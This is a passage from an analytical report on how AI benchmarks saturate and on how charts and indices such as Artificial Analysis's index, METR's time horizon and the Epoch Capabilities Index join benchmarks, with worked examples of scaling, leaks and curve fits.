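The index also rises when a test is too hard. If the five best models all score between 17% and 20% on a test of 1,000 questions, the index is 0.91. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say it is often difficult to tell apart from saturation. The difference matters a great deal for a stacked trend, because scores on a stagnant benchmark may be about to jump, while those on a saturated one have no room left to rise.

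They then looked for properties associated with saturation. A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. In the example above, a test of 16,000 questions with the same scores of 94% and 90% would have an index of 0.25 instead of 0.71.

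Age has only a weak effect on saturation in the raw data. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. One reason may be how the sample was chosen. It included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. Tests that saturated quickly and fell out of use are therefore likely to be missing, and the old benchmarks that remain are the ones that lasted. Even so, these percentages are hard to reconcile with a standard benchmark lifetime.

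### How designers aim at the frontier

A question tells us most about the best models when they answer it correctly about half the time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the value of a single question as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models and φ is a function that is highest when the two are equal. The term z, between 0 and 1, stands for how predictable the question has become through leaks or tuning. They leave the exact shape of φ open. On the logistic curve, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time therefore gives only 19% as much information as one it gets right half the time. A question that it gets right 5% of the time is equally poor.

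So a designer who wants to rank the current models has good reason to set a test's difficulty near the limit of what the best ones can do. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that questions become more and more expensive to write as difficulty rises, because fewer people can write them. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that runs a platform in this labour market. If their assumption is right, designers will find it harder to write a new test that is far beyond the best models, and new tests will tend to saturate sooner even if models improve at a constant rate.

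The most direct way to make a benchmark hard for the best current models is to screen its questions against them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-written questions in many academic subjects, the organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, dropped questions that more than four of eight models got right. It also raised the number of answer options from four to ten, which lowers the blind-guessing score from 25% to 10%. Google has gone further by asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

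Screening out questions that existing models can answer makes the first scores on a benchmark misleadingly low. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 proposed questions, and the designers give it one attempt at each. They remove the 300 or so that it gets right. The model scored 0% on the remaining 700, but if it tries them again it will get about 30%. A new model that is equally able but makes different mistakes will also score about 30%, which will look like progress. In practice, a model that fails a question once will often fail it again, which makes the effect smaller, as does screening with several models or several attempts. But some of the early rise in scores on any screened benchmark probably comes from the screening.

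Epoch AI sorts the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark into tiers of difficulty, from advanced undergraduate mathematics up to research level in Tier 4, which it added in 2025. Mathematicians judged the difficulty, so the tiers do not depend directly on which problems a particular model failed. But Epoch AI added Tier 4 while models were improving on the first three.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the non-profit, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, calibrates the difficulty of its tasks through controlled tests with people, and each generation has to advance as frontier models do. People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3, so the human result is at the ceiling and cannot be used to measure how much harder the test is than its predecessors. A line drawn through all three generations would also join two different kinds of task, because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2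 set fixed puzzles, while in ARC-AGI-3 a model has to explore an interactive environment and work out its goal without instructions (ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*).

A designer can also make a test harder by changing the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes 544 simple text and image prompts, grouped into families of four related prompts. The best five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts, so the benchmark was saturated at launch. When models get credit only for consistent success across a family, the same five average 85.8% and range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

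Most of this change follows from multiplication. If a model succeeds on each prompt independently, a 96% success rate becomes 85% for four successes in a row, and 98% becomes 92%, so a two-point gap between models grows to seven. In logits, however, the gap is 0.71 for one success and 0.75 for four, so the difference in ability is almost the same. Requiring four successes mainly raises the benchmark's difficulty by about 1.4 logits, which puts the models on a steeper part of the curve, where their scores are easier to tell apart.

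Index publishers do something similar when they keep only the hard part of a test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a science test, and a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Developers also change which tests they report. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, names nine benchmarks and indices in OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026. They include none of the five tests whose curves Krakauer fitted. Thezvi adds that companies select such charts to make their models look good.

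### Launch scores and lifetimes

The designers' habits could produce a smooth line by themselves only if new benchmarks started at about the same score and lasted for about the same time. The table lists six benchmarks with reasonably firm dates. ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam each have two rows because the result depends on the software or the scoring rule. Scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE, the two sets of language tasks, are relative to human performance.

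| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | below people | above people | about a year |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | below people | above people | at most 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | near 0% for language models | about 98% (2026) | over six years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | about 14 months |
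| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) | not saturated |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's adapter | March 2026 | no score | 99.9% (September 2026) | about 6 months |
| Humanity's First Exam, single attempts | November 2026 | 98% | 98% | none |
| Humanity's First Exam, whole families | November 2026 | 92.4% | 92.4% | not saturated |

Scores at launch range from 0.5% to 98%, and times to saturation from zero to more than six years. Even the two oldest entries are uncertain. According to Contextual AI, SuperGLUE took less than a year to saturate, whereas Esposito and Zhang cite the designers of BIG-Bench, a later benchmark, as saying that systems surpassed people on SuperGLUE within 18 months. Both can be true, since 18 months is an upper limit, but a plot of benchmark lifetimes would look different depending on which account was used.

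ARC-AGI-1 shows that a long period of flat scores does not mean a benchmark will last. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure, and suggest that expert design may make a test more durable. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5*, reported a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI gives 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's scores fit the third shape in the survey by Ott and colleagues, a long flat period and then a burst. Expert design may have delayed saturation, but one benchmark is not enough evidence to tell.

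The row for FrontierMath Tier 4 combines scores from two versions of the test. The launch score, which QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), is for the original 50 problems. The latest score is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. If many of those errors were in the answers, the highest achievable score on the original set was well below 100%, and models might have levelled off there while the test still seemed to have plenty of room for improvement. The correction would then have raised the highest achievable score as well as making the measurement more accurate.

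The two rows for ARC-AGI-3 differ only in the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Treated as ordinary percentages, these scores are 3.7 logits apart, which is 85% of the ability gain needed to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. This gap appeared on one day with one model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaints that the higher score depended on the adapter. Both scores are valid, but a chart that switched from one harness to the other would show a jump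 in ability that the model did not make.

The harness also affects how well the test can measure differences in performance. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as ARC Prize raised the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum. With the adapter, the model scored between 98% and 100% at all four effort settings, too close to the ceiling to show whether extra effort helped.

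Even benchmarks launched within a year of each other can show different rates of progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 can be compared by converting their scores to logits and assuming that both have a slope of 1, as a chart-maker without a bridge between them would. On that assumption, the best models gained about 6.6 units on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months and about 5.8 units on ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, in less than six months. The second rate is about twice the first, although models from some of the same companies produced both. A stacked trend would appear to accelerate if it went from FrontierMath to ARC-AGI-3 and to slow down if it went the other way.

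The table therefore does not support the idea that designers build benchmarks on a schedule regular enough to make a smooth line. Benchmarks can make uneven progress look smooth in other ways. A chart that averages many tests will smooth out their bursts. If the jumps on ten benchmarks come at independent times, the random variation in their average is about a third of that in a single benchmark. A chart-maker can also leave out benchmarks on which scores stayed flat for years or that models passed at once, and most published charts show well-known tests, which are the ones on which scores moved.

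### Leaked questions and tuning

Scores on a fixed test can rise for three reasons. The model may have become better in general. It may have been trained on the test's format, for example through many similar questions. Or the answers may have been in its training data because someone had copied the test to a website. Only general improvement reliably carries over to the next benchmark, so the distinction matters for a trend stacked from several benchmarks.

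A leak also distorts the link between benchmarks. Suppose a model would score 60% on an old test without a leak, but has memorised a quarter of the answers. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the others, so it scores 70%. On a test with a slope of 1, this raises its apparent ability by 0.44 logits. If we use this model to place a new, clean test on the same scale, we will overestimate the new test's difficulty by 0.44 logits, and the ability of every model we later measure with it by the same amount. The same leak at each of the four joins in the chain of five benchmarks would add 1.8 logits to a true rise of 22, or about 8%. Leaks of that size would not account for a long upward trend, but they might account for a small change of pace if they became more common over time.

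SWE-bench Verified had both leaked tasks and faulty scoring. Akhtar and colleagues use it as an example of a plateau caused by the test itself. In *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, The Decoder describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that wrote only correct solutions might stall at around 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, so progress past a plateau could reflect memory.

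Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not stop developers from training on the same kind of question, and genuine improvement saturates a test whether or not its questions are secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out even a large benefit from secrecy.

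None of these surveys can separate the causes of saturation. Deveci and Ataman say it is generally unknown whether skill or contamination drives it. They observe that scores often drop when a harder benchmark replaces an older one, and suggest that leaks may have inflated the old scores. But scores would also drop if the new test were harder, as it usually is by design. Akhtar and colleagues compare benchmarks at one moment, so they can report that older tests tend to be more saturated but cannot say whether leaks, tuning or better models caused this. Krakauer notes that designers write tests with current models in mind while companies optimise their models against known tests. Because of this feedback, the scores cannot show how much each side contributed.

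Researchers could separate the causes better by comparing scores on new versions of the same test. A model that has memorised answers should score lower on fresh questions written to the same specification. A model that has only practised the format should do well on those questions but worse on a test of the same skill in another format. A model with the general skill should do well on both. The fresh questions would have to be as hard as the old ones, which researchers can check by testing older models whose training data predates the original test.

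There is some indirect evidence that much of the improvement is general. Deveci and Ataman report that when a model improves on one benchmark, it usually improves on others that test the same type of reasoning. Memorising the answers to one test would not produce that pattern, but training on a family of similar tests could. Developers have an incentive to do this when customers and investors compare their models on those tests.

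## Published charts that join benchmarks without a common scale

Customers and investors usually look at charts and indices that combine many benchmarks. Some of the best-known ones are made without estimating how much harder each new test is than the last.

### Curves rescaled to a human baseline

The chart by Kiela and colleagues, which Contextual AI redrew in 2023, places the first published result on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. Others have adopted the format. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* plots the same data, from 1998 to 2023, with the first results at −100. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* compares AI results on eight benchmarks from Stanford's 2025 AI Index Report with human baselines.

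The slope of a curve on such a chart is the share of the original gap between machines and people that closes in a year. Each benchmark has its own gap, so each curve has its own unit. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first systems scored 60% on one and 85% on the other. A year later, models have gained five points on both. The first curve has risen from −1 to −0.83 and the second from −1 to 0, so the second looks six times as steep. In logits, the gain on the second test is only about twice as large (0.46 against 0.21). Most of the difference in steepness comes from where the first systems started.

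How far a curve can rise above zero depends on how many mistakes people make. If the first systems scored 60%, a perfect model is plotted at 0.33 when people score 90%, but at 0.05 when people score 98%. A curve that flattens just above the human line may have reached the maximum possible score.

The chart also doesn't show how much harder each benchmark is than the last. A new test starts at −1 whether it is slightly harder or much harder, so the chart cannot show how much progress has accumulated. In 2023 Contextual AI found one language benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, on which models were still relatively far from human performance. Its tasks are a challenging subset of a larger collection, so its lower curve partly reflects the choice of tasks.

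Dates are more reliable than slopes, because a year is the same length on every curve. Contextual AI's main conclusion from the redrawn chart was that benchmarks still went from launch to solution at a very different rate than before the recent boom in AI. That is a fair reading, but models can also reach the human line sooner on a test because its designers set it closer to what they could already do.

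The date when a model crosses the human baseline also depends on whose scores set it. If a model family starts at 60% and gains ten points a year, it passes a group that scores 80% after two years and a group that scores 90% after three. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that human baselines often come from a narrow population, and proposes calibrating test questions against the world's population on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do would be one level below a task that one in a hundred can do. Different tests would then share a unit, but it would measure how rare a skill is among people, which can differ from how hard it is for a computer. Multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, for example, is very rare among people and trivial for a computer.

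### An index that averages percentages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on about ten benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. VentureBeat says developers and corporate buyers closely watch Artificial Analysis's rankings. The company also publishes a history of the index's versions, which shows which benchmarks it swapped and when.

| Version | Start | Added | Removed |
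|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025, AA-LCR | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, GDPval-AA, IFBench |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
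| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GDPval-AA v2, SciCode, AA-LCR |

The content moved from exam questions and short programming problems towards long office and software tasks. Version 5.0 kept none of the tests from version 4.1 unchanged, but it included newer editions of Terminal-Bench, CritPt and AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and how often a model makes things up.

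Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several benchmarks because they had saturated. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, and, in September, GPQA Diamond, because they no longer separated frontier models well enough. It had held back changes to keep the index stable during several big launches, then brought forward parts of version 5 because the frontier was moving so quickly. It also wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to game, and raised their share of the index's weight from 20% to 40%.

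Because the company keeps adding tests that are hard for the best models, the top score tends to stay near the middle of the scale. GPT-5.2 led with 51 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with 60 on version 4.1 in June, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63 on version 4.1.1 in August. The top score on version 4.3 in September was 53. A line joining these scores would rise 12 points in seven months and then fall 10 points in one, although no model had become worse.

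The company rescores models, so we can compare the same models on two versions. The scores below come from its June, July and September announcements.

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 16 |

The weaker models lost more points. The gap between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Claude Fable 5 grew from 18 to 24 points, so a chart drawn on version 4.3 would show the same two models a third further apart.

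These shared models form a bridge, and a chart-maker could use them to convert one version to the other. A stretch and a shift that match the first and last rows give

old score = 0.75 × new score + 22.5

For Sol, Terra and Luna the formula gives 57.8, 54.0 and 51.0, all within 1.3 points of the published scores. It does worse for the two strongest models of early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, while Opus 5 scored 63 and 51. The formula predicts version 4.1.1 scores of 62.3 for Astra and 60.8 for Opus 5, which puts them in the wrong order. Because the two versions order these models differently, no formula that preserves their order can convert one set of scores into the other.

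The reversal comes from the choice of tests. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 49.0% for Opus 5. The same test affects how large OpenAI's progress looks. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, was about two points on the summer versions of the index, four on version 4.2 and six on version 4.3, which came out three days after 4.2. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a tenth of the weight, so Astra's 19.2-point lead over Sol on it accounts for 1.9 of the six points.

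Even changing the graders can shift a model's score. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A few weeks earlier, only three points had separated first place from third.

The components don't all share a unit either. Most are percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects that carries 15% of the weight, uses Elo, the rating system from chess. A given Elo gap corresponds to fixed odds that judges will prefer one model's work to the other's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Astra's lead of about 85 Elo points over Sol on this test therefore adds about 0.6 points to its index score relative to Sol's. A different divisor would be just as defensible and would change how much each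 Elo gap affects the index.

Artificial Analysis avoids mixing versions in its charts by scoring all models on the current one. In July it used version 4.1 to look back as far as late 2022 (Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026)). That is the right way to draw such a chart, but each new version also changes the earlier part of the curve, and models from 2022 probably score so close to zero on tests written for 2026 models that the chart can't distinguish them.

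People who copy scores from the site need to record the version. Raschka (2026), who lists the index beside descriptions of 110 models, keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. By early November, only 15 of his entries had a total score on version 5.0, so anyone using his list to link it to the previous version would have at most 15 models to compare.

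The total in his data also depends on the category weights. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general tasks, for a total of 26.0 with equal weights. With the version 4.3 weights of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, the same scores would average 28.1.

### Exponential fits to bounded scores

People also produce misleading trends by fitting exponential curves to a single benchmark, whose score cannot pass 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a spring 2026 post on the Splained Substack, examines four such charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School.

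On GPQA Diamond, scores range from about 12% to 94%. Mollick's fitted curve reaches 100% at the end of 2025, and his chart draws it as a flat line from there. The latest eight models all fall below the curve. If each model were equally likely to fall above or below a well-fitted curve, this would happen about once in 256 tries. Successive models from the same few companies aren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests that the curve is the wrong shape. The 12% score is also odd, because GPQA has four options per question and guessing earns 25%. That model may have failed to give answers in a form the grader could read.

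The other three charts have less data:

- On GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of human experts, the curve fits five models closely and doubles every 237 days. It stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 83%, and would have passed 100% around 21 April.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, none of the nine models had reached 40%, so the ceiling was still far off. But the curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between, and the post judges that a straight line would fit about as well.
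- On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, the curve doubled about every three months and was due to reach 100% within weeks.

The post is right that a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, but it goes too far in concluding that the charts are evidence of slowing improvement in AI. It notes that the smallest step in the GDPval series was the 12 points from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4. That step took the score from 71% to 83%, which doubled the odds of success from 2.4:1 to 4.9:1 in about three months. This does not prove that ability was improving faster, but a smaller gain in points near the top of a scale is not evidence that improvement was slowing.

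The post's argument about cost is better. On the puzzle benchmark, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt and GPT-5.2 cost $5.07, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from spending more on each attempt, which a chart of scores against release dates doesn't show.

### S-curves in the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no 100% ceiling, so an exponential curve is at least possible there. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula behind it:

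chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that METR estimates for each model. In a 2025 study, METR plotted the logarithm of h against release dates and found a nearly straight line, with h doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had said that an S-curve would put this point far in the future.

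They also built a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning ability is what companies have added since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

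The product of several S-curves can look exponential because its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Well before its inflection point, a standard S-curve grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises by one unit per unit of time. Well after it, the logarithm hardly rises. If three such curves flatten one after another, the logarithm of their product rises at a rate of 3, then 2, then 1, and then stops rising. The growth continues only if new technologies keep appearing, as successive types of accelerator did on the Livingston curve.

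If all the components were equally steep, the doubling time could only get longer. METR has found a shorter doubling time since 2023, so the explanation works only if reasoning rose more steeply than base ability. The equation allows this, but the speed of recent progress then depends on a component with little more than a year of data.

Ge and colleagues measure fit by the average squared error in h, which is 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that this comparison is unfair because METR fitted the logarithm of h. The longest horizons dominate squared error in h. Missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 100 to the total, while predicting two minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute adds only 1. A curve fitted this way can be wrong by a large factor about early models with almost no increase in total error, and those models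 are the evidence for whether growth has been exponential since 2019.

They also concede that their models have more parameters and that they tested every fit on the data used to make it. They write that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. In the abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth. The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML also has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

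Ge and colleagues claim that models' ability itself will level off, because companies exhaust the methods that have been raising it. Saturated benchmarks are no evidence for this, since scores flatten once models can answer nearly all of a test's questions, even if the models keep improving. A flat time horizon would be evidence, but only while METR has enough long tasks to measure it. METR could check whether its tests had caused a plateau by adding longer tasks and rerunning the same models. If they had, newer models would pull ahead again.

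METR has responded to S-curve arguments in general, without naming Ge and colleagues. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This also limits METR's own position, because if the data cannot locate a ceiling, they cannot show that it is far away. An independent reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four trend shapes, one of them saturating, fit METR's results equally well but give different forecasts. One of the main authors of METR's study had already warned, in a note that METR (2026) published in January, that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

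### How the plateau forecast has done

The single S-curve failed quickly. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passes through that value, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, according to a METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR had published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint's data stopped one model earlier.

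The two-part model is harder to judge because it makes the same forecast as METR's exponential for the first half of 2026, and both forecasts were too low. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, to about three and a half hours. At one doubling every seven months, the best model should have reached about six and a half hours by February. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month.

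Changing the tasks also changed METR's trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR used the same unit throughout, the time people need to complete a task. Its trend still depends on which tasks it includes, but less than a trend made from raw percentages would.

The forecast is distinctive in predicting a levelling off after July 2026, which METR's tasks can no longer test. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If later models all measured near 16 hours, the chart would appear to show the predicted plateau even if the models were still improving.

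On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Ability on these tasks was therefore still rising, but this doesn't show whether growth was slowing, because an S-curve also keeps rising for some time after its inflection point.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), uses the Wharton forecast as an example of a common mistake. He argues that every exponential ends eventually, but that this is no reason to expect it to end at the moment of the analysis. He compares the forecast with official solar power forecasts, which predicted year after year that growth was about to level off. For a trend nobody understands, he suggests assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019, he gets a 22% chance that the trend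 ends within two years.

That figure depends on the starting date. By his rule, the chance that a trend T years old ends within two years is 2/(T + 2), which is 22% for a seven-year-old trend. If we date the trend from the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about 1.7 years old when he wrote, and the chance is 54%. Alexander counts a series of technologies as one trend, while Ge and colleagues ask how long the latest one will last. So they disagree mostly about whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time, which Ge and colleagues say their model cannot predict.

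## How the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how much harder each new test is than the one it replaces, which an average of percentages does not do. Ho and colleagues explain the method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

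### A table that is four-fifths empty

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. The average model has about seven scores and the average benchmark about 35. Epoch AI produced some of these scores itself, running tests such as GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath in the same way for every model. The rest come from benchmark makers and AI companies, whose test conditions vary.

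The Epoch Capabilities Index excludes models with three or fewer scores, and systems built around a model to do well on one benchmark. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse. If a model has several results on a benchmark under different settings, the index uses the best one. This slightly favours models tested under many settings. For example, if five settings give results that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the five will on average be 2.3 points above their mean.

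Empty cells are not a problem by themselves, because a program can estimate a model's ability from the benchmarks it was tested on, but it matters which cells are filled. If the 1,324 scores were scattered at random, any two benchmarks would have about seven models in common. But companies test new models on new benchmarks, so two benchmarks from the same year may share dozens of models, while two from different eras share hardly any.

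### The first version of the fit

The program starts with a value of 0 for every model and benchmark and a slope of 1 for every benchmark. It uses the logistic formula to predict the score in each filled cell, squares the difference from the actual score and adds up the squares. It then adjusts the values and slopes together until the sum is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The calculation takes a few seconds.

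The index has 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or 255 parameters. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope by convention leaves 253 to estimate, with about five scores per parameter. Fixing other benchmarks instead changed the estimated abilities very little.

Unlike educational testing, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The index therefore treats a score on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions the same as a score on a fifty-question test. In this version, a gap of ten percentage points between a predicted and an actual score adds the same amount to the total error on every benchmark, however noisy the benchmark is.

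### The current version

Epoch AI has since replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each number. The published index value is the mean of a model's range, and Epoch also publishes an interval that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The logistic formula is the same as before, but each benchmark now has its own noise level, σ_b, which the program estimates along with everything else. The typical miss also depends on the expected score μ:

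standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 0.1, the typical miss is 10 points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points when it is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%.

The rule for including models is also stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, though Epoch uses all the scores of any model that qualifies. Epoch applies the rule after adjusting scores for guessing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which uses the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are, reports that this adjustment sets the result of random guessing to zero. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%.

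The rule makes sense because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability. But it also means that Epoch can place a frontier model on the scale only if benchmark designers have produced at least four tests that are hard for the model but not nearly impossible. Suppose a new model has results on twenty benchmarks and scores above 90% on seventeen of them. It does not qualify, however capable it is, because at most three of its scores are in the middle range.

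The fit still needs two conventions, so Epoch now sets the sum of all the difficulties to 0 and the geometric mean of all the slopes to 1. This way, no single benchmark serves as the reference. Epoch then stretches and shifts the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. At launch, the second anchor was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

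We can use the anchors to convert roughly between the two scales. In the paper, GPT-5 at its high setting is 0.84 units above the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October release. The paper's rate of progress for the best models, 0.55 units a year, is about 13 index points a year if the 0.84 gap corresponds to 20 points, or about 16 if the 0.68 gap does.

This choice of anchors makes every other gap a multiple of the gap between those two models. If the raw gap is 2.0 between the anchors and 1.0 between two newer models, the newer models are 10 points apart. If new benchmark results then reduce the estimated gap between the anchors to 1.6 and leave the newer models where they were, the newer models will be 12.5 points apart. Someone comparing the two editions might conclude that progress had been 25% faster than previously thought.

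Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the ratio between two gains within one edition of the index. If models gained twice as much in one year as in the year before, that remains true on the new scale. Epoch AI therefore says that absolute slopes are meaningless but that relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. It also warns that a model's value may move slightly when new results come in, even if its own scores haven't changed, and that it may revisit the scale's anchors.

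Because Epoch fixes the anchors' scores, those scores have no uncertainty, and the other models' scores include the uncertainty about the anchors instead. If the raw gap between the anchors were uncertain by 10%, that alone would make the score of a model at 170 uncertain by 2 points. Each interval therefore shows the uncertainty in a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

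Epoch's comparison of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which share a difficulty of 145.4, also gives the scores to expect at particular index values.

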